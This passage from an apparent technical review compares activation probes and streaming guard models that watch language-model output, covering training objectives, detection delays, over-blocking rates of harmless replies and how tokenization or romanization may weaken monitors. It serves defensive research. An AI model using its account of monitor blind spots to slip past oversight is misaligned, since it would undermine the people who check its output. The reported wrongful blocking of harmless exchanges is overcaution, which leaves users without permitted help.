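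Several training systems already follow this rule. The server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores the tokens after each reply. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) records them in a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the model, and *Polar* (2026) uses a similar gateway. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the token IDs of the prompt and the reply. An operator could send the same records to a probe or a streaming monitor that shares the model's vocabulary.

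Customers of commercial services often can't get the original token sequence. In the *Tokenization Multiplicity* tests, the interfaces for Gemini, Claude and one GPT model returned only text and a token count. A monitor run by an outside company would therefore have to re-encode the text.

A provider can instead prevent the mismatch during generation by excluding any token that would make the reply non-canonical. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* tested this on German tasks with two open models. Quality scores fell by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the margin of error, and generation slowed by at most 0.003 seconds per token. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, use a similar check for a watermark that hides one bit in each token, because a single merged token could shift all the later bits. Such checks make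 replies safe to re-encode, but a parser can still rewrite a tool call, and a template can still drop the reasoning.

Passing token numbers ties the monitor to one vocabulary. A guard model with a different vocabulary can't use the numbers, but it is valuable partly because it has different glitch tokens, can come from a different developer and can stay in place when the operator replaces the monitored model. Even a guard that shares the vocabulary may do better with text, since re-encoding turns an odd split into the canonical tokens on which the guard was probably trained.

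Original tokens are therefore the better input for activation probes, and text is usually the better input for guard models. An operator who runs both can save each token's ID and its position in the text, then use these to match the probe's scores to the passage that the guard judged. Zhang and Cao estimate that saving this data takes tens of bytes per token.

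## Direct comparisons of token, segment and sequence monitors

After deciding whether a monitor receives tokens or text, an operator still has to choose whether it makes a decision for each token, each segment or the whole sequence. Seven studies compare these options. They measure accuracy on text with ordinary token boundaries, but not robustness when the boundaries change.

### The case for each unit

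A monitor that decides at every token can stop a reply within a few words of the point where it becomes harmful, and a reviewer can use its scores to find that point. But it has to decide before the sentence is finished. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that stops a reply about preventing an overdose at the word "overdose".

A monitor that judges the whole sequence also has the ending, so it can recognise such a reply as harmless. But by then the user has either read the reply or waited for all of it, and a single verdict doesn't show where the harm is.

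Segment-level monitors classify a window of neighbouring tokens or a whole sentence at a time. This delays the decision by some words but provides more evidence than a single token. The delay and the amount of evidence depend on the tokenizer if the window has a fixed number of tokens, but not if the segment is a sentence.

Token, segment and sequence monitors differ mainly in how much evidence an alarm requires and whether later text can still prevent one. They differ less in the text they take into account than their names suggest, because in most streaming monitors each token's score already depends on all the text before it.

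### Probes that follow single words

The case for segments rests mainly on work by He and colleagues, who built activation probes for conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where researchers and attackers use much the same terms. Their work builds on the 16-token probe of Cunningham and colleagues. In training, each conversation has a single label, and the loss gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows. A probe can reduce this loss by reacting strongly to a few hazardous terms, but it then raises false alarms when a student or a novelist uses them. Adding harmless conversations from the same fields to the training data had not solved this problem.

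The new objective has two parts. Let mₜ be the mean raw score of the 16 tokens ending at position t, and let z be the average of the eight highest values of mₜ. The loss for one conversation is

L = BCE(y, σ(z)) + 0.01 × (1 − y) × V.

Here y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, σ converts a raw score into a probability, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. V measures how uneven the window scores are:

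V = Σ pₜ (mₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ, with pₜ = σ(mₜ / 2),

where μ is the average of the mₜ with the same weights. The weights make high scores count more. Suppose a harmless conversation has ten windows, nine with a raw score of −4 and one with +2. The ordinary variance is 3.2, but V is 8.7. If all ten windows had the same score, V would be 0. The factor 1 − y switches the penalty off for harmful conversations, which may contain several separate harmful passages. Applying it to all conversations made the results on the chemical tests slightly worse.

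He and colleagues report a gain of 35.55% over the earlier probe in the detection rate at 1% false alarms, using Llama-3.1-8B and the biological test sets. This figure is probably in percentage points, although their wording suggests a relative gain, because the 16.80% gain they report beside it in log-space AUROC is exactly the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Log-space AUROC covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives each factor of ten equal weight, so a monitor that scored at random would get about 2%. The ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, because it mostly reflects performance at false-alarm rates that no large service would accept.

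Most of the improvement came from one of the two biological test sets, in which the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology. On that set, log-space AUROC with Qwen3-8B rose from about 35% (calculated from the published averages) to 66.9%. On the other set, where the harmless items were ordinary chats, it rose from 86.7% to 94.1%. With Gemma 2 9B, the gains were 27 points on the first set and 1 point on the second. This pattern fits the explanation that the earlier probe responded to technical terms.

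With Llama, averaging the top eight windows accounted for 13.5 of the 16.8 points, and the penalty added the rest. At runtime the probe uses a moving average instead, so the gain from averaging the top windows must arise in training.

### Segments compared with whole conversations

The study is also nearly a controlled comparison of granularities, since it trained probes with different aggregation rules on the same models and data. The table shows log-space AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven chemical and six general test sets. In the general sets, the monitor must judge whether a conversation has high stakes, for example for someone's health or legal status. The last row shows results for a language model that the team fine-tuned to classify whole conversations.

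| Monitor | Decides on | Chemical tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | whole sequence | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Average weighted towards high scores | whole sequence | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Average with learned weights | whole sequence | 75.1% | 69.7% |
| Highest weighted window | segment | 70.1% | 62.8% |
| Earlier 16-token probe | segment | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| New probe | segment | 81.7% | 66.5% |
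| Fine-tuned classifier | whole sequence | 66.4% | 74.0% |

The two 16-token probes do best on the chemical tests, while every whole-sequence monitor does better than any segment-level probe on the general ones. He and colleagues suggest two reasons. Conversations in the weapons domains average about 3,000 tokens and the general ones about 300, so the general ones contain less sustained evidence to collect. The general datasets also define their target more loosely. A third possibility is that the chemical tests favour some probes by accident, because the harmful items come from testers' attacks and the harmless ones from exam questions and other public datasets, so differences in style and length may help to separate them.

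The new probe seems to trail on general text by more than the study's summary suggests. The summary puts it at most 1.4 points behind the best baseline, but when the published results for the six datasets are averaged, it trails the best whole-sequence probe by 3.2 points with Llama, 2.4 with Qwen3 and 4.4 with Gemma 2. On the chemical tests, it leads the earlier probe by only 1.7 to 2.8 points, and with Llama the lead is about as large as the variation between training runs.

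The new objective doesn't remove the problem with keywords either. The team wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, around 64 hazardous terms. All the probes and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these than on the normal tests, so monitors that score tokens aren't the only ones that react to keywords. The new probe's AUROC was 1.5 points higher than the earlier one's with Llama and 2.7 points higher with Qwen3. Most probes also flagged players who asked for advice on a game about spreading a disease.

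On the chemical tests, the choice of activations mattered more than replacing the earlier 16-token probe with the new one. Reading the output of the feed-forward networks instead of the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, raised log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points. He and colleagues also found that probes could reach an AUROC of 98.85% on text obscured at the character level if the monitored model had learned to read it.

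### Training for the whole reply or for each token

*SingProbe Technical Report* also compares four training objectives, using the same probe design, model and data for each. The four include the team's own versions of the objectives from Cunningham and colleagues and from *Kelp*. The two AUROC columns are averages over three streaming benchmarks. One compares each reply's highest token score with the reply's label, and the other compares every token's score with that token's label.

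| Training objective | F1, whole replies | AUROC, whole replies | AUROC, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token | 0.854 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.863 | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.873 | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Kelp's training objective ranked whole replies best but was the worst at locating harm. It pushes the first ten tokens of every reply towards "safe" and the last ten towards the reply's label, and it discourages changes in between. This gives the probe little information about where the harm begins. The objectives of SingProbe and of Cunningham and colleagues both put more weight on tokens that already score high, which shifts the learning signal towards the harmful part. SingProbe increases this weighting gradually so that random high scores early in training don't dominate, but its token AUROC is only 0.0003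 higher than that of Cunningham and colleagues.

The comparison may understate Kelp's performance, because it used Kelp's objective without the small recurrent network normally trained with it. *Kelp* reports that the two depend on each other. On replies to prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, a simple probe had an F1 of 0.50 when a single flagged token triggered an alarm. Adding only the objective lowered F1 to 0.41, adding only the network raised it to 0.51, and adding both raised it to 0.83.

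### Three streaming monitors and two home grounds

ToRA, the monitor of Zibakhsh and colleagues, is between a probe and a guard model. It reruns the upper half of the monitored model's layers with small trained changes to the weights, and reuses the stored computations for earlier tokens. The team compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe on 813 unsafe replies from the Qwen3Guard developers' test set. They set the thresholds so that at most 5% or 1% of a separate set of safe replies triggered false alarms.

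| Measure | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, 5% limit | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| First alarm inside the harmful passage, 5% limit | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| False alarms on other safe replies, 5% limit | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Detected, 1% limit | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Added time per token | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| AUROC on SingStreamBench | 0.945 | 0.986 | 0.928 |

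SingProbe comes last on the Qwen test set and first on SingStreamBench, which its own developers built. ToRA had an advantage on the Qwen test set because it learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream's verdicts. SingProbe had an advantage on SingStreamBench because, according to Zibakhsh and colleagues, the language model that marked the benchmark's onsets also labelled SingProbe's training data. The tests also measure different things, since one scores monitors at a fixed threshold and the other scores only how they rank replies.

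The monitors also weren't equally strict when their detection rates were compared. On safe replies from another dataset, Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA had false alarm rates well above the intended 5%, while SingProbe's was just below it. A lower threshold for SingProbe would have narrowed the gap in detection rates.

The size of the monitored model matters too. All three monitors watched a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a probe can only use what that model computes. In the Sing Team's own tests, replacing a smaller model with a larger one raised SingProbe's average F1 on freely generated replies from 0.47 to 0.65, measured against the majority verdict of three other detectors. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a simple probe on ToRA's data, using the same three layers that SingProbe uses, and it reached a response F1 of 72.5, compared with 81.5 for ToRA. Adapting the upper layers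 therefore helps a small model considerably, but nobody has yet shown that it helps a large one as much.

### Accurate at the end, unreliable on the way

A monitor that judges complete replies well can still miss most unsafe replies while they are being generated. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained a version of ToRA with labels only on the final tokens. Its F1 on complete replies was about 81.5, the same as the full version's. But with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected only 19.9% of unsafe replies during generation. Training on 128 additional positions per reply raised this to 83.5%. The ablation in *Kelp* has the same pattern. Adding Kelp's objective to its recurrent network barely changed the F1 for complete replies in the WildGuard test (0.84 to 0.85) but raised the streaming F1 from 0.51 to 0.83.

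The cause is probably the same in both cases. Labels at the end of a reply don't constrain the earlier scores, and a single high score triggers an alarm. To keep false alarms at 5%, the operator then has to set the threshold so high that most harmful replies pass.

Li and colleagues tested a classifier trained on complete replies by having it judge every partial reply. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 36.8%. SCM, a monitor of the same size that they trained for partial replies, had a rate of 2.3%. The smaller models showed the same effect. A developer who turns a whole-sequence guard into a streaming monitor by running it more often should therefore expect many more false alarms, even if the tokens are ordinary.

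When SCM required 10 flagged tokens instead of 1 to stop a reply, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. On average, SCM stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens, or roughly 75 words into an average-length reply. Stopping that early is useful only if the harm has already begun, but the human annotations for *NExT-Guard* suggest that SCM often triggers too soon.

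### Token and sequence versions of the same guard

Qwen3Guard has a version that judges complete text and a streaming version that judges tokens, so the two approaches can be compared within one model family. The whole-text version does slightly better on replies. *NExT-Guard* reports that its average F1 score is higher by 2.9 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.0 at 4 billion and 2.0 at 8 billion. *SingProbe Technical Report* finds a lead of 1.2 points for the largest model in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. On user prompts, where both versions can use the complete text, *NExT-Guard* reports almost no difference, while *SingProbe Technical Report* finds the streaming version 1.8 points ahead.

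The gap is wider on harmless text about sensitive subjects. Wang and colleagues tested the smallest models on GPT-4o's replies to harmless requests of this kind. The streaming version wrongly blocked 28.4% of these exchanges, compared with 17.1% for the whole-text version. On disguised harmful requests, the streaming version let through just over half as much harm as the whole-text one.

A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms and fewer misses. The maximum rule has the same effect when a monitor gets many chances to raise an alarm, so the result may reflect strictness more than the ability to recognise harm. Comparing the guards at the same false-alarm rate would settle this, but Wang and colleagues used each guard's standard settings.

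The paper's own system, FreoStream, adds a second check. When the streaming guard flags a token, a verifier predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about it and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". When the monitored model was GPT-4o, the wrongful blocking rate was 7.2% with the verifier and 28.7% without it. For DeepSeek-R1, the verifier reduced the rate from 19.4% to 9.4%. A larger streaming guard achieves much of the same effect without a verifier. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly blocked 11.4% for GPT-4o and 11.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Generation continues while the verifier works, so some harmful text may appear before the second verdict.

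*NExT-Guard* converts a whole-text guard into a token monitor without training the guard further. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, and selects about 32 features that are much stronger in unsafe examples than in safe ones. Their weighted sum is the token's score. Its average F1 on replies was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming monitor and 77.7 for the original guard.

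Almost all of this lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the original guard 63.2. On the other two datasets, NExT-Guard scored 3.6 and 2.2 points below the original guard. The SafeRLHF scores also depend heavily on the version of the dataset or its labels. The 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard scores 61.7 on SafeRLHF in one study and about 90 on a dataset of the same name in *SingProbe Technical Report*. NExT-Guard shows that a guard trained on complete text contains usable information at each token, but its higher average is weak evidence that token monitoring is more accurate.

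### Delays counted in tokens

Streaming studies often report how many tokens pass between the onset of harm and the alarm. These counts are comparable only if the monitors use the same tokenizer on similar text. A delay of seven tokens is about five words at 1.3 tokens per word, but less than two words at 4 tokens per word. A monitor with a finer tokenizer can therefore appear slower even when the user sees fewer harmful words before the alarm.

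The three monitors that Zibakhsh and colleagues compared all use the Qwen3 vocabulary, so their median delays in tokens are comparable. At the 5% limit, the median delay was five tokens for ToRA and seven for SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream. That difference is still too small to matter, because the annotators marked only the first unsafe sentence, and the harm may begin several words into it. Qwen3Guard-Stream's two-in-a-row rule also accounts for at least one token of its delay. At the 1% limit, the delays differ more clearly, at about 8 tokens for ToRA, 12 for SingProbe and 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

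Delay also depends on which replies a monitor catches, since a missed reply has no delay. A monitor that detects only obvious cases may look faster than one that also finds difficult cases after a few more words. In a pilot, a version of ToRA that had learned no onsets detected 85.0% of unsafe replies, slightly more than the final version, but its median delay was 25 tokens. Reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading.

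Li and colleagues express the delay as a share of the reply, so splitting the text uniformly into more tokens does not change the result. However, a delay of 18% is 18 words in a 100-word reply and 180 words in a 1,000-word reply. Within one language, the number of characters shown after the harmful passage begins is a better measure. Characters carry different amounts of information in different scripts, so a comparison between languages should also report what share of the harmful passage the user could read.

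### What the comparisons leave untested

None of the comparisons described here changed the tokens while keeping the text the same, and none presented the same messages in several scripts. A few results provide indirect evidence about how token boundaries affect monitor reliability.

He et al. divided one of their biological test sets into English and non-English parts. A probe trained only on English had an AUROC of 99.88% on the English part and 99.66% on the other. This is encouraging because the other languages probably had more tokens per word. But the two parts contain different conversations, and separate AUROCs can't show whether finer tokenization raises all the non-English scores, which would also raise the false-alarm rate at a shared threshold.

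Their test of the moving average suggests the opposite. The average gives each new score a weight of 0.1, so the last 28 tokens carry about 95% of the total weight. Larger weights, which shorten the memory, gave worse results throughout. Splitting words into more tokens also shortens the memory, measured in words. At 4 tokens per word, a weight of 0.1 covers about as many words as a weight of 0.28 does at 1.3 tokens per word, and 0.3 was one of the settings that did worse. Finely split text might therefore lower accuracy even if every token score were as good as before.

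In *Kelp*, probes for Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when trained on replies from Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-8B's own, but notably worse when trained on replies from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that different token boundaries contribute to this gap. That seems unlikely, because Qwen3-8B processes the Llama replies with its own tokenizer before the probe learns from them. Differences in style and in how the models refuse requests are more plausible causes, but the study tested none of these explanations separately.

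### The missing experiment

An experiment on robustness would give the same messages to the same monitors while varying segmentation, script and aggregation rule in every combination:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | canonical; retokenized at the same length; retokenized at twice the length |
| Script | native; romanized; mixed |
| Aggregation | maximum; two flagged tokens in a row; 16-token window; eight highest windows; mean; score at the last token |
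| Monitor | activation probes on two models with different vocabularies; a streaming monitor that shares the model's vocabulary; a guard model |

The monitored model and the first two kinds of monitor would have to receive token IDs directly. The guard model would receive plain text, so its verdict should not change with segmentation. One of the vocabularies should split the chosen languages into tokens long enough to be retokenized, which rules out Qwen3's vocabulary for Bengali script.

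The experimenters can save the token scores once and apply every aggregation rule to them. They should then repeat each calculation after reducing the scores within each word to a single score. If this removes a difference between canonical and longer sequences, the number of tokens caused it. If the verdicts change between sequences with the same number of tokens, unfamiliar boundaries are the more likely cause. Some probes are trained with a particular aggregation rule, so a second set of runs should train a separate probe for each rule.

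Script is harder to isolate, since romanization changes the characters. But the experimenters can split the romanized version into smaller tokens until it has as many tokens per word as the native version. If romanization raises the miss rate by about the same amount with and without this adjustment, the number of tokens explains little of the increase. The romanized messages should be written by people rather than a translation program.

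For each rule, the experimenters would fix the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary canonical text. They would report misses, false alarms and delay in characters, and count the verdicts that change in each direction. They could then reset the threshold for each condition. Errors that disappear after the reset come from a shift in the scores, which an operator can correct, while the remaining errors show that the monitor has become worse at separating harmful from harmless text.

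Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the tokens. Zibakhsh and colleagues ran ToRA on identical sequences with two versions of the software, and 0.16% to 0.26% of the token verdicts differed. Repeating the run on the canonical tokens would measure this background rate.

The sample has to be large because false alarms are rare. If new boundaries cause false alarms on 0.8% of harmless messages and remove them on 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would show eight new false alarms and three removed, a difference that could easily be chance. A sample of 5,000 would show 40 and 15, which is very unlikely to be chance. Testing four monitors on these 5,000 messages and 2,000 harmful ones, in nine combinations of script and segmentation, takes about 250,000 runs. Most of these are single passes through a model without text generation.

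The experimenters should also let the monitored model answer the harmful messages in every condition and count how often it complies with a message the monitor missed.
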